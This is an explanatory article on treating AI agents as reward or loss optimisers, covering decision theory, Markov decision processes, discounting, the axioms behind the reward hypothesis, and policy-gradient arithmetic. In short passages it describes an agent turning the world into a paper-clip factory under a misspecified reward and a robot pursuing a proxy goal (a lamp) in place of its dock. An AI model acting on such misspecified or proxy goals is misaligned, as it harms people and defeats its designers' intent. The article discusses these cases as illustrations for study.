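# Intelligent agents as optimisers of a reward or a loss, and how machine-learning training fits that description

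## What does it mean to call an intelligent agent an optimiser?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is any system that receives observations and chooses actions. The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) points out in *If We Succeed* that a person, a robot, a company and a thermostat all qualify. In the standard description, an agent is intelligent to the extent that its actions increase a number called a reward or decrease one called a loss, which measures error. Calling the agent an optimiser means describing its behaviour by the number it makes large or small.

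### Where the description comes from

The idea is much older than computers. Russell begins with Aristotle, for whom deliberation concerns means and takes the end for granted. In the seventeenth century Antoine Arnauld accounted for uncertainty by proposing that people should maximise the *expected* value of the outcome, which is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Daniel Bernoulli then replaced money with utility, an internal measure of what an outcome is worth to the person who gets it. In the twentieth century John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory an axiomatic basis. If an agent's preferences obey certain rules of consistency (for instance, an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C), then one can view the agent as having a utility for every state and choosing actions that maximise expected utility. The theorem does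 not require the agent to contain a utility function or to calculate with one.

AI adopted this idea. Its first researchers, in the 1940s and 1950s, needed a notion of intelligence to build on, and although some of them set out to imitate human thinking, the field settled on rationality. Russell and Norvig (1995) wrote in their widely used textbook, *Artificial Intelligence*, that a rational agent "is one that does the right thing", and the right action is, to a first approximation, the one that makes the agent most successful. The definition therefore needs a performance measure, a criterion for scoring the agent's success. The full definition, given on a course page from Simon Fraser University, is that for every possible sequence of observations, a rational agent should select the action that it can expect to maximise the performance measure, given that evidence and whatever knowledge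 its makers built in. The page adds that reading an agent's program is not necessarily enough to tell whether the agent is rational, because the same program can be sensible under one measure and foolish under another.

Russell now calls this way of building machines the "standard model", in which people define the objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. Other fields also use this model. Control theorists minimise a cost function, statisticians minimise expected loss, and economists maximise utility or welfare.

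### Agent, environment and policy

A small robot that has to find its charging dock in a maze illustrates most of the vocabulary. The *agent* is the robot's control program. The *environment* is everything the program acts on and receives observations from, including the walls, the dock and the robot's own wheels. At each step the program receives an *observation*, such as a camera picture of what lies ahead, and chooses an *action*, such as moving forward one square or turning left. The *history* is the sequence of observations and actions so far. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) writes it as o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂ and so on, and defines a *policy* as a rule that takes the history and the latest observation and returns a probability for each action. "Turn left at every blank wall" and "at a junction, go left with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2"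 are both policies.

Storing the whole history takes a lot of memory and is often unnecessary. If the robot's square and heading determine the probability of everything that can happen next, they form a *state* with the Markov property, which means that nothing earlier adds any information. A *Markov decision process* is an environment in this form. It consists of the possible states, the possible actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and the reward for each step.

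This is a strong simplification, because a camera image usually contains less information than the state. Murphy (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning* that a picture of a door might fit many places in a maze, each of which calls for a different move. A designer can always restore the Markov property in theory by counting the entire past as part of the state, but the state then grows with every step.

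### Reward, return and the discount

A *reward* is a number the agent receives after each step. The robot might get 1 on reaching the dock and 0 everywhere else. The *return* is the sum of rewards from some point onwards. Later rewards usually count for less in this sum, because each step of delay multiplies a reward by the *discount* γ, a number between 0 and 1.

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

In Murphy's example, γ is 0.99. An agent that collects a final reward of 1 after 15 steps has a return of about 0.86, and one that needs 17 steps has about 0.84. The shorter route has the higher return even though the final reward is the same. The *value* of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state on. If the robot's policy takes 15 steps half the time and 17 steps the other half, the value of its starting square is about 0.85. An optimal policy is one with the highest value,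 and "the agent maximises reward" is shorthand for the agent following such a policy. Because value depends on the total reward, a good policy may pass up a reward now for larger ones later.

How much immediate reward an agent should give up for later reward depends on the discount factor γ. Suppose an agent chooses once, at the start, between two options. Option A gives a reward of 1 at every step, for ever. Option B gives 0 now and 2 at every later step. Both discounted sums are geometric series, so A is worth 1/(1 − γ) and B is worth 2γ/(1 − γ).

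| Discount γ | Option A | Option B | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 18 | B |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | neither |
| 0.4 | about 1.67 | about 1.33 | A |

The rewards are the same in every row. One way to understand the reversal is to interpret the discount γ as Murphy does, with the interaction having a 1 − γ chance of ending at the next step. At 0.9, the interaction lasts ten steps on average, which gives B plenty of time to make up for its slow start. At 0.4, it lasts fewer than two on average and usually ends before B's first reward. At 0, only the immediate reward counts, so B is worth nothing.

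The discount is part of an agent's goal, because two agents with the same rewards and different discounts can have different optimal policies. It also keeps an endless sum of rewards finite. Without it, A and B both add up to infinity, and one has to compare their average reward per step instead, which in the long run is 1 for A and 2 for B. Bowling and colleagues also conclude that the discount is part of the goal, but they start with preferences over histories. They show that if those preferences satisfy certain axioms, the preferences determine the discount, which may vary from one step to the next.

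The boldest claim for the optimiser description combines two statements. McCarthy (2007), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, defines intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from reward), proposed in 2004 the *reward hypothesis* that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal that the agent receives. Bowling and colleagues observe that these statements together imply that solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI.

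John McCarthy, who helped found the field, did not consider his definition of intelligence final. In the same text, he answers "Not yet" to the question of whether there is a solid definition that doesn't depend on human intelligence, because nobody can characterise in general which computational procedures count as intelligent. Sutton's hypothesis concerns what a reward can express. It does not settle whether an agent that learns from a reward ends up pursuing what the reward expresses.

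### Parameters, loss and training

A person could write down the rules for the policies above, but in machine learning the rule comes from training. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (Juliani, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2022) describes machine learning as optimising a model on a set of data so that the model performs a task. The model is typically a neural network, a formula with a great many adjustable numbers called *parameters*. Training means changing these parameters.

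A spam filter turns a message into a probability that the message is spam. One of its parameters might be the weight on the word "prize". In supervised learning, people supply example messages labelled with the right answers, and the *loss* measures how far the filter's output is from the right answer. If the loss is the squared error and the right answer is 1 (spam), an output of 0.7 gives a loss of 0.09 and an output of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.01. *Gradient descent*, the usual way to reduce the loss, calculates for every parameter at once which direction of change would lower the loss, then shifts each parameter a small distance that way. If a heavier weight on "prize" would lower the loss, gradient descent raises that weight slightly, then moves on to the next batch of messages.

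A filter could get a low loss by memorising its examples, so engineers keep some messages out of *training* and measure the loss on those as a *test*. Juliani and colleagues point out that machine learning typically assumes that the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. They wrote in 2022 that a person who has only ever seen camels in deserts will recognise one in a green pasture, but typical AI systems will not. A good test score is therefore evidence of how well a system will do on new cases like those it was trained on, but not necessarily on different kinds of case.

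An agent can learn in much the same way. The policy becomes a network whose parameters determine the probability of each action, and a learning algorithm changes the parameters to raise the expected return. Murphy's notation separates two processes. At each step, the policy turns the agent's internal state into an action. On a slower timescale, the learning algorithm uses observations, actions and rewards to update the policy's parameters. So the reward is an input to the learning algorithm, but it need not be an input to the policy. Once training is over, the robot can drive to its dock without any device supplying rewards.

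### How far a loss is a negative reward

Minimising a loss is mathematically the same as maximising a reward equal to its negative, so the choice between them doesn't affect which parameters are best. Control theorists write costs where reinforcement-learning researchers write rewards, and Murphy treats this as a difference of notation for the same set-up.

A supervised loss and a reward give the learner different information. Suppose a network has to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and it outputs "wolf" for a picture of a husky. A supervised loss compares that output with the label "husky", so the correction directly favours the right answer. If the network instead receives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, it gets only the 0. This rules out "wolf" but leaves 999 candidates, because a reward scores the action taken and gives no direct information about the others.

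An agent also usually can't tell from its reward how much better it could have done. A squared error of 0 is known to be perfect because it can't go any lower, but a return of 0.84 looks the same to the learner whether or not a better 15-step route existed. *Regret* measures this shortfall as the gap between the agent's expected reward and that of a reference policy, but calculating it requires already knowing how well the reference policy does.

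The spam filter and the robot also get their data differently. The filter's mistake on one training message has no effect on which message comes next, because the dataset is fixed. The robot's actions determine which pictures it gets. If it always turns left at the first junction, it never collects any data about the right-hand corridor, where the dock may be. Unlike a supervised learner with a fixed dataset, an agent therefore has to *explore*, which means trying actions that look worse to find out whether they are. A crude but common method is to act at random a small fraction of the time. With two actions and a random choice on one step in ten, the agent takes the better-looking action with probability 0.95 and the other with probability 0.05.

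Delay makes learning harder still, because the robot's single reward of 1 arrives at the end of 15 moves and does not show which of them helped. Juliani and colleagues write that two considerations, interaction and future return, separate reinforcement learning from the rest of machine learning.

A system can have a reward without acting in a world that its actions change. In Murphy's example of online advertising, a system receives the features of a web page and chooses an ad, and its reward is a click. Whether or not the user clicks, the system gets no direct evidence about the ads it did not show, so the feedback counts as a reward. But the model assumes that the choice of ad does not influence which page comes next, so the system has no long chain of consequences to plan for. Researchers call this kind of problem a contextual bandit, after the slot machine.

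### Three things called "the objective"

In the phrase "the system optimises its objective", "objective" can mean what the designer wants, the signal used in training, or what the trained system pursues. The designer of the maze robot wants it to reach its dock without hitting the cat. The training signal is 1 at the dock and 0 elsewhere. The trained robot pursues whatever it steers towards once it is running, which may be in a building quite unlike the training mazes.

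A training signal fails to match what the designer wants whenever it leaves out something the designer cares about. Murphy uses a thought experiment from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a user rewards an agent for making as many paper clips as possible and forgets to add constraints such as not killing people. An optimal agent may then convert the whole world into a paper-clip factory. The mistake is in the reward the user wrote, not in the agent's optimising. Russell thinks people have very little chance of specifying their objectives completely and correctly outside artificial settings such as a simulated Go board, so he would rather build machines that stay uncertain about the objective.

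Even if the reward correctly captures what the designer wants, the trained system may pursue something else. Suppose a robot is rewarded for reaching its charging dock, and in every training maze the dock stands under a green lamp. A policy that heads for the dock and a policy that heads for green lamps then earn identical returns, so the reward does not favour either one. In a new maze with the lamp and the dock in different corners, the two policies go different ways, and the trained robot may go to the lamp and run out of charge.

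Bowling and colleagues draw part of this distinction by separating the case where the agent itself holds the preferences from the case where a designer has a goal in mind for some other, learning agent. They are concerned with whose preferences the reward has to express. Their theorem does not establish what a particular network will do after training, and no theorem about rewards alone could.

Whether the word "pursues" applies to a machine such as a thermostat depends on what it means to have a goal. Matuschak's *Rich Sutton*, a page of notes on a 2016 essay by Sutton, summarises the answer that Sutton takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett: a system has a goal when thinking of it as having one is a useful way to understand its behaviour. On this view, a goal depends partly on the observer, but people can still test claims about it. "It is going to the dock" and "it is going to the lamp"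 predict the robot's movements equally well in every training maze, so a perfect training score cannot show which description is better. Moving the lamp away from the dock can, because the two descriptions then predict different movements.

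## Can every goal be written as a reward?

A reward of 1 on arrival expresses the goal of reaching a charging dock. A suitable reward is less obvious for a household that wants variety at dinner, or for a taxi passenger who will not trade any safety for speed. Bowling and colleagues showed that a reward can express a goal exactly when the goal satisfies five conditions, or axioms. A critic of the reward hypothesis therefore has to either find a reasonable goal that breaks one of the axioms or reject their definition of a goal.

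### Goals as preferences over histories

They treat a goal as a ranking of histories. Because actions have uncertain results, the ranking also covers lotteries over histories, such as a 90 per cent chance of reaching the dock and a 10 per cent chance of falling down the stairs. The ranking does not depend on the environment, which only determines which lotteries the agent can get. One policy is better than another if the lottery it produces ranks higher at every step from some point onwards.

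Four of the axioms come from von Neumann and Morgenstern. *Completeness* means that the ranking covers every pair. Given an apple and a banana, a diner must prefer the apple, prefer the banana or like both equally. *Transitivity* rules out cycles. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea would keep paying a penny to swap each drink for the one they prefer, and would never stop.

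*Independence* requires that a part shared by two lotteries not affect which one the diner prefers. Suppose the diner prefers an apple to a banana. One coin gives an apple on heads and chocolate on tails, and another with the same weighting gives a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. The diner should prefer the coin with the apple. *Continuity* requires that if the diner likes apples best, then bananas, then chocolate, some weighting of a coin between apple and chocolate is exactly as good as a guaranteed banana.

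A ranking satisfies all four axioms if and only if some utility function u gives higher expected utility to whatever ranks higher. The function's zero point and unit are arbitrary, like those of a temperature scale, so a utility of 7 means nothing on its own.

### From utility to reward

Utility belongs to a whole history, whereas a reward arrives at each step. Getting from one to the other is easy if the reward may depend on everything that has happened. Let h be the history so far, t the latest step (an observation and an action), and h·t the history h followed by t. The reward can then be the change in utility:

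r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

If the utility starts at 0 and is 3, 2 and 7 after the first three steps, the rewards are 3, −1 and 5, which add up to 7. The intermediate terms always cancel, so the total reward equals the utility of the whole history. Every goal that satisfies the four axioms can therefore be written as a reward, but calculating that reward may require remembering the entire past. For a goal such as never eating the same lunch twice, the reward depends on every earlier lunch.

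Reinforcement learning normally uses a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the latest step. For this, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*. Roughly, putting the same step t in front of two histories may shrink the difference between them by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, but may not reverse it. The exact version compares two lotteries:

- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and B otherwise
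- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and A otherwise

The agent must be indifferent between them. When γ(t) is 1, this means that if a fair coin decides whether the agent gets A or B, and step t has to come before one of them, the agent has no preference about which one step t delays.

The rest is short algebra. Indifference means equal expected utility, so multiplying through by 1 + γ(t) gives

u(t·A) + γ(t)u(B) = u(t·B) + γ(t)u(A)

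Now let A be any history h and let B be the empty history, with a utility of 0. Writing r(t) for the utility of the single step t, this becomes

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Applying the same formula to h, then to what remains of h, and so on, turns the utility into a discounted sum of rewards that each depend on only one step. The algebra can be reversed, so a goal has a Markov reward if and only if it satisfies all five axioms.

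Ordinary preferences can break the fifth axiom. Someone who prefers soup to pasta for dinner may prefer pasta if they had soup for lunch. Bowling and colleagues mention people who prefer $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100 days, but on day 100 take the $100 instead of waiting a day for the $110. In both cases, adding the same steps in front reverses a preference, and no factor between 0 and 1 can do that.

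### A goal that no Markov reward expresses

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) took a fixed environment and a set of acceptable policies, and asked whether some Markov reward gives those policies a higher value than all the others. Sometimes no such reward exists, and their simplest example has only two states and two actions.

Suppose the states alternate between morning and evening, and the actions are drinking tea and drinking coffee. A policy is acceptable if its morning and evening drinks differ. Let m(tea) be the reward for tea in the morning, e(tea) the reward for tea in the evening, and likewise for coffee. After discounting, the mornings have total weight M and the evenings have total weight E. These weights are the same for every policy because the drinks don't affect which state comes next.

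| Morning, evening | Value | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| tea, coffee | M·m(tea) + E·e(coffee) | yes |
| coffee, tea | M·m(coffee) + E·e(tea) | yes |
| tea, tea | M·m(tea) + E·e(tea) | no |
| coffee, coffee | M·m(coffee) + E·e(coffee) | no |

The values of the two acceptable policies add up to M·m(tea) + M·m(coffee) + E·e(tea) + E·e(coffee), and so do the values of the two unacceptable ones. Because the sums are equal, no reward can give both acceptable policies higher values than both unacceptable ones. For the same reason, a reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal makes all four optimal.

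Either acceptable policy is easy to reward by itself. For tea then coffee, the designer can give a reward of 1 for tea in the morning and 1 for coffee in the evening. Expressing "either order, as long as the drinks differ" is difficult because the right drink in the evening then depends on the morning's drink. Bowling and colleagues say this goal violates the fifth axiom.

Adding memory to the state solves the problem. The evening becomes two states, "evening after tea" and "evening after coffee". The reward is 1 for coffee in the evening after tea, 1 for tea in the evening after coffee, and 0 for everything else. Both acceptable policies now receive 1 a day, and both unacceptable ones receive 0. The proof no longer applies because the morning drink now affects which state comes next, so the weights differ from policy to policy. Only the scoring needs this memory, since a person can stick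 to tea in the morning and coffee in the evening without remembering anything.

Here the repair adds only one past drink to the state. In another of Abel and colleagues' examples, an agent on a grid must always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is, and the repair adds only the last move. But for the lunch that never repeats, the state has to include every past lunch, so it keeps growing.

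Such goals aren't rare. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no Markov reward, and the share that had one fell as the policies in a set became less alike. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or determines that none exists. Finally, they prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

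Bowling and colleagues object to defining a goal as a set of policies. If the goal already lists the acceptable behaviour, achieving it takes no intelligence beyond carrying out an item on the list. The definition also allows goals about situations that never arise. In another of Abel and colleagues' examples, only one policy is acceptable, and it differs from an unacceptable policy only in a state that neither ever reaches. Both policies produce the same histories, so no reward can distinguish them, and neither can any goal under Bowling and colleagues' definition. Treating the two policies as equivalent seems right for a delivery robot, but less clearly right for someone who wants to be the sort of person who would return a lost wallet, even if they never find one.

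### Do reasonable goals satisfy the axioms?

Completeness is doubtful when values are hard to compare. Bowling and colleagues cite the philosopher Ruth Chang on justice and mercy. A judge torn between a just sentence and a merciful one need not consider them equally good. If the judge did, a slight improvement to either sentence would settle the matter, and often it doesn't. A reward assigns a number to each outcome, so anyone who writes one has to rank the two sentences or treat them as equal, even when the judge does neither.

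A common defence of the axioms is that an agent that breaks them will sometimes choose a strategy worse in every respect than an available alternative, as with the pennies paid for tea, coffee and water. *There are no coherence theorems*, a 2023 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, denies that any theorem establishes this for agents in general. Gaps in a ranking are less harmful than cycles, because an agent with gaps can protect itself by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already turned down.

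The best-known challenge to independence comes from the economist Maurice Allais, who in 1953 described two choices. In the first, a person can take $1 million for certain, or a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many people take the certain million. In the second, a person can take an 11 per cent chance of $1 million or a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, and many of the same people choose the chance of $5 million.

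These choices conflict. Both options in the first choice include an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, and both options in the second include an 89 per cent chance of nothing. Without the shared part, each choice is between an 11 per cent chance of $1 million and a 10 per cent chance of $5 million with a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Independence requires the same answer each time, so no assignment of utilities to sums of money fits both answers.

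Bowling and colleagues respond to evidence of human irrationality in general, without discussing Allais by name, by distinguishing people's goals from the behaviour with which they pursue them. This reply works for people who change one of their answers once they see the conflict. Others stand by both answers, because ending up with nothing after refusing a certain million would be especially painful. A ranking of histories can accommodate them too without violating independence. The history includes the refused offer, so "nothing, after refusing a certain million" can have a lower utility than "nothing, after a long shot". But the more finely we distinguish outcomes in this way, the fewer choices the independence axiom rules out.

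Attitudes to risk raise a similar problem. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent receives a random reward of 0 or 1, then chooses a further reward of 0 or 1. Suppose its goal is a high average return minus c times the variance, a measure of how widely the return is spread. Always choosing 1 gives a return of 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the random reward always gives a return of 1, with no variance. If c is above 2, the agent does better by choosing the opposite.

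So an agent that has just received 1 turns down another 1, only to make its return match what it would have got had the random reward been 0. As Bowling and colleagues point out, a Markov reward can produce this policy if the state includes the random reward. But the underlying ranking still violates independence. With c = 3, a certain return of 1 scores 1, and an even chance of 1 or 2 scores 0.75. If each option has only a half chance of happening, with a return of 10 otherwise, the order reverses, because the first then scores about −55 and the second about −49.

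Limits on averages have the same effect. Suppose a delivery firm wants to make as many deliveries as possible while keeping its expected emissions within a cap. A plan with 10 deliveries goes one unit over the cap, so the firm prefers a plan with 6 deliveries that exactly meets it. Now suppose the firm will close for the day if a fair coin lands tails, making no deliveries and emitting one unit less than the cap. The 10-delivery plan now averages 5 deliveries and meets the cap, while the 6-delivery plan averages 3, so the firm switches to the 10-delivery plan. If the coin lands heads, the firm carries out a plan it would have rejected without the coin toss.

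Bowling and colleagues think this is much harder to defend than rejecting independence in the abstract. They argue that what is best after a given history should not depend on pasts that never happened. That is persuasive for a single day. Over a year of such days, however, the closures do happen, and the firm may reasonably care about its total emissions. It can then keep a running total in the state and include a penalty in the reward for exceeding the annual cap.

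### Several objectives and one number

In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues argue that an intelligent agent has several conflicting objectives and so needs a vector of rewards, one number for each objective. They were answering David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton, who had claimed that maximising a single reward is enough to account for intelligence. Silver and his co-authors had anticipated the objection, writing that one number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time, and attitudes to risk.

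Vamplew and colleagues reply that weighted combinations miss some good compromises. Suppose a taxi can follow three policies, which score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for speed and energy saving. If the weights add up to 1, the compromise always scores 4 and one of the extremes always scores at least 5, so no choice of weights favours the compromise. But a passenger who judges a trip by its worse score would choose the compromise.

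This objection applies to weighted sums but not to single-number rewards in general. At the end of the trip, the taxi could receive a reward equal to the smaller of its two totals, as long as the state includes both. A reward can encode caution about money in the same way. If the utility of a sum is its square root, $49 for certain has a utility of 7, while an even chance of $100 or nothing has an expected utility of only 5.

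Strict priorities are harder to capture. Suppose a passenger always chooses the safer ride and uses speed only to break ties. This passenger prefers a slow safe ride to any gamble between a fast safe ride and a crash, however small the chance of a crash. There is therefore no break-even point, which violates continuity, and Vamplew and colleagues are right that no single number can fully represent such a ranking. In one city with a fixed list of routes, a large enough penalty for crashes still leads to the same choices. If unequal crash probabilities differ by at least one in a million, the penalty must be more than a million times the largest gain from speed. A city with smaller differences would need a larger penalty. But few people have such priorities, since someone who did would never take a taxi if staying at home were even slightly safer.

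Vamplew and colleagues also appeal to biology, but the separate drives they cite are evidence of how evolution built animals and don't show what a single number could express. They argue that because pain demands an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days, no single reward signal could combine the two. But a reward can depend on the animal's state, so that food is worth more to a starving animal and an injury brings a large penalty at once.

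Their argument about learning is stronger. If the price of energy doubles, an agent that has learned about speed and energy separately can recombine them immediately, but one that has only received the combined number can't tell which part of it came from energy. In *Scalar Reward is Not Enough*, a short summary of the argument, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2023) add that specifying several rewards will usually be easier than designing one that captures everything.

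Even with several rewards, the agent has to choose one action. Rodriguez-Soto (2026) notes that most methods for multiple objectives assume a utility function that combines them into a single value. So the dispute is largely about whether to combine the objectives before or after learning. Silver and his co-authors are right that one number is enough to express any goal that satisfies the axioms, but that does not mean one number is the best thing to learn from.

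### If every policy maximises some reward

The opposite worry is that rewards can express too much. A robot that only twitches is a perfect reward maximiser if its reward is 1 whenever it twitches and 0 otherwise. Shah points out in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* that the same construction works for any policy. After each history, the utility is 1 if the agent does what the policy does and 0 otherwise. If everything maximises some reward, calling a system a reward maximiser gives no information about its behaviour.

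This is compatible with the result of Abel and colleagues, because the trick makes one chosen policy optimal, whereas their counterexamples require a reward to separate a whole set of policies from the rest. One reward can make tea then coffee optimal, and another can make coffee then tea optimal, but without memory no single reward makes exactly those two orders optimal.

One response is to restrict what the reward may depend on. *A simple toy coherence theorem*, an essay on the AI-safety research website Alignment Forum, concedes that any policy is optimal for some reward if the reward at every step can be chosen freely. Calling a policy optimal is more informative when only the final state has value. Suppose a robot can reach the kitchen or the study from either of two corridors, and it goes to the kitchen from one and to the study from the other. If its policy is optimal and it cares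 only about where it ends up, it must be indifferent between the rooms, so it cannot prefer the kitchen.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, disputes Shah's conclusion and argues that considerations of consistency still push systems towards pursuing particular outcomes. That is plausible for a system that already has preferences about outcomes, because its inconsistencies leave it with less of what it prefers. The twitching robot loses nothing by twitching, so this pressure does not apply to it.

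Another response is to compare the reward description with other descriptions of the same system. Dennett distinguishes two ways of predicting a system. The *physical stance* uses its construction and the laws of physics. The *intentional stance* treats it as a rational agent and predicts that it will do whatever serves its goals, given its beliefs. One can take the intentional stance towards anything, but it doesn't always help. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses a falling stone. Saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain the curve of its path, which Newton's laws predict. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. For the network that picks moves in the Go program AlphaGo, "it wants to win at Go" is much shorter than a mechanical description, which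 is a huge list of numbers.

Orseau and colleagues turn this comparison into a calculation. They call a system a *device* if a rule from inputs to outputs describes it best, and an *agent* if a goal does. They test this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. As a device, the triangle chooses each move based on its last move and what is in front of it. As an agent, it heads for one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes. They calculate how probable the observed moves are under each description, averaging over all the rules for the device and all the goals for the agent. They then use Bayes' rule, starting from even odds, to calculate the probability that the triangle is an agent.

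The table gives the negative logarithm of the probability of the moves, so a lower number means a better fit.

| Behaviour | As a device | As an agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps (36 would do) | 83.53 | 72.04 | agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | device, barely |

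For the magenta balloon, the gap of 6.85 means that the moves are about 940 times as probable for an agent as for a device. The triangle still counts as an agent when it takes nearly twice as many steps as necessary, so it does not have to be a perfect optimiser. When it changed course from one balloon to another, a model of an agent with one fixed goal fitted its moves worse than a model of a device, but a model of an agent that could occasionally switch goals fitted much better.

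This answers the triviality objection. A reward function that rewards each move the policy makes is at least as complicated as the policy, so describing the system with it has no advantage over describing the system as a device. In the most general version of the method, a device's weight halves with every extra bit in its description, and goals can be weighted the same way.

The result depends on the observer's list of possible goals and rules. The calculation classified the triangle as a device when it followed the walls, but the list included only the four balloons as goals, not "stay close to a wall". The tests show that the calculation matches intuition in simple cases, but they are not evidence about trained networks, because the experimenters steered the triangle themselves.

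Explanations of the robot's behaviour can also be tested in new environments, as with the dock and the lamp. A reward of 1 for every move that the robot made in one maze gives no prediction for a different maze, because it doesn't cover the new squares. A mechanical rule such as "turn right at every wall" still applies in the new maze, so its predictions can be tested there against those of "it is going to the dock".

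### Reward as a notation

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare goals with language. "Rex chased the cat" and "the cat was chased by Rex" differ in *syntax*, the form of the expression, but have the same *semantics*, or meaning. They treat a reward as syntax whose meaning is a preference between policies. Doubling every reward changes the syntax but not the preference.

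Some less obvious changes to the reward also leave the ranking of policies the same. In *reward shaping*, a designer adds extra rewards for progress to make learning easier. In Abel and Ho's example, a runner who wants to finish the Boston marathon in under four hours also tries to beat the previous day's time. If only improvements earn the extra reward, the best plan is to keep getting slower and then faster again for ever. To prevent this, slipping back has to lose as much reward as improving gains. The designer can do this by giving each state s a score Φ(s) and adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for a move from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. Over an endless run with γ below 1 and bounded scores, the intermediate terms cancel and the discounted additions sum to −Φ of the starting state whatever the agent does, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

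On this view, a reward that copies a policy also differs from one that expresses a goal. A reward of 1 for each move along the shortest route may have the same best policy as a reward for reaching the dock, but other policies rank differently under the two. A detour that still reaches the dock does well under the dock reward but may score poorly under the route reward.

Abel and colleagues proved that some environments contain tasks that no Markov reward can express. Abel and Ho restate this result as though it held for every finite environment, which is too strong. In an environment with one state and two actions, a reward can favour either action or neither, and this covers every possible set of acceptable policies.

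If reward is a notation for goals, there can be others. Temporal logic states conditions on the order of events, such as "visit the kitchen, then the study, and never enter the cellar". A reward-producing program is code that calculates the score, so it can count, compare and store information. Abel and Ho list both as more expressive than Markov rewards. But Markov rewards have a practical advantage, because an agent can calculate the value of a state from the values of the states that follow it. This technique, *dynamic programming*, is the basis of many planning and learning methods.

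## What do a loss and a reward do to the network being trained?

Even a reward that expresses a goal perfectly affects a network only by changing its parameters, usually by a small amount at a time. Working out one such change by hand shows what information gets into the network. A loss is easier to start with, because a training step on a reward is a variation on a training step on a loss.

### One step on a loss

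A network that sorts pictures produces one raw score, or *logit*, for each category. The *softmax* function turns these scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives an example in which a picture gets logits of 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog. The exponentials are 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35, so the probabilities are 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10.

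The usual loss for such a network is the *cross-entropy*, minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer. If the picture shows a chicken, the loss is 0.37. If it shows a dog, the loss is 2.30. Writing z for the logits, p for the probabilities and y for the right category, the loss is

L = −log p(y) = log(Σ exp z(k)) − z(y)

Gradient descent needs the slope of L with respect to each logit z(j). The slope of the first term is exp z(j) divided by the sum of the exponentials, which is just p(j). The second term contributes −1 for the right category and nothing for the others. So

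slope for z(j) = p(j) − target(j)

where the target is 1 for the right category and 0 for the rest. For the chicken picture the slopes are 0.21, −0.31 and 0.10. Gradient descent moves each logit against its slope, so with a step size of 0.1 the chicken logit rises by 0.031 and the other two fall by 0.021 and 0.010. The probability of "chicken" goes from 0.689 to 0.700.

In practice, the step changes the weights that produce the logits. In a network with one layer, the slope for a weight is the slope for its logit times the input that the weight multiplies, so the weights that multiply a pixel with value 0 don't change. In deeper networks, the same calculation continues backwards layer by layer.

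People usually care about how many pictures the network gets wrong, and cross-entropy is a substitute for that. Gradient descent can't use the number of errors, because a tiny change to a weight almost never changes which category scores highest, so the slope is zero. Cross-entropy always has a slope, but training may never minimise it, however long it lasts. As Dive into Deep Learning points out, if some set of weights already classifies every training picture correctly, doubling all the weights lowers the loss further, and no finite weights reach the minimum.

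### One step on a reward

Now suppose the outputs are probabilities of actions, π(a), and each action a has an average reward r(a). There is no target. The quantity to increase is the expected reward:

E[R] = Σ π(a) r(a)

Write ∇ for the gradient, the list of slopes with one entry per parameter. The rewards don't depend on the parameters, so

∇E[R] = Σ r(a) ∇π(a)

This sum needs the reward of every action, and the agent only finds out the reward of the one it takes. A fact about logarithms gets around the problem. Since ∇log π(a) equals ∇π(a) divided by π(a), we can replace ∇π(a) with π(a) ∇log π(a):

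∇E[R] = Σ π(a) r(a) ∇log π(a) = E[R ∇log π(A)]

The sum is now an average over actions A that the agent samples from its own policy π. The agent can estimate this average by acting once, observing the reward R, and calculating R ∇log π(A).

∇log π(A) is the direction in which to change the parameters to make the sampled action more likely. R scales the change, and a negative R reverses its direction. The average is over actions the agent itself takes, so frequent actions get frequent updates. The logarithm corrects for this because its derivative is 1/π(a), which makes each update larger for actions the agent rarely takes.

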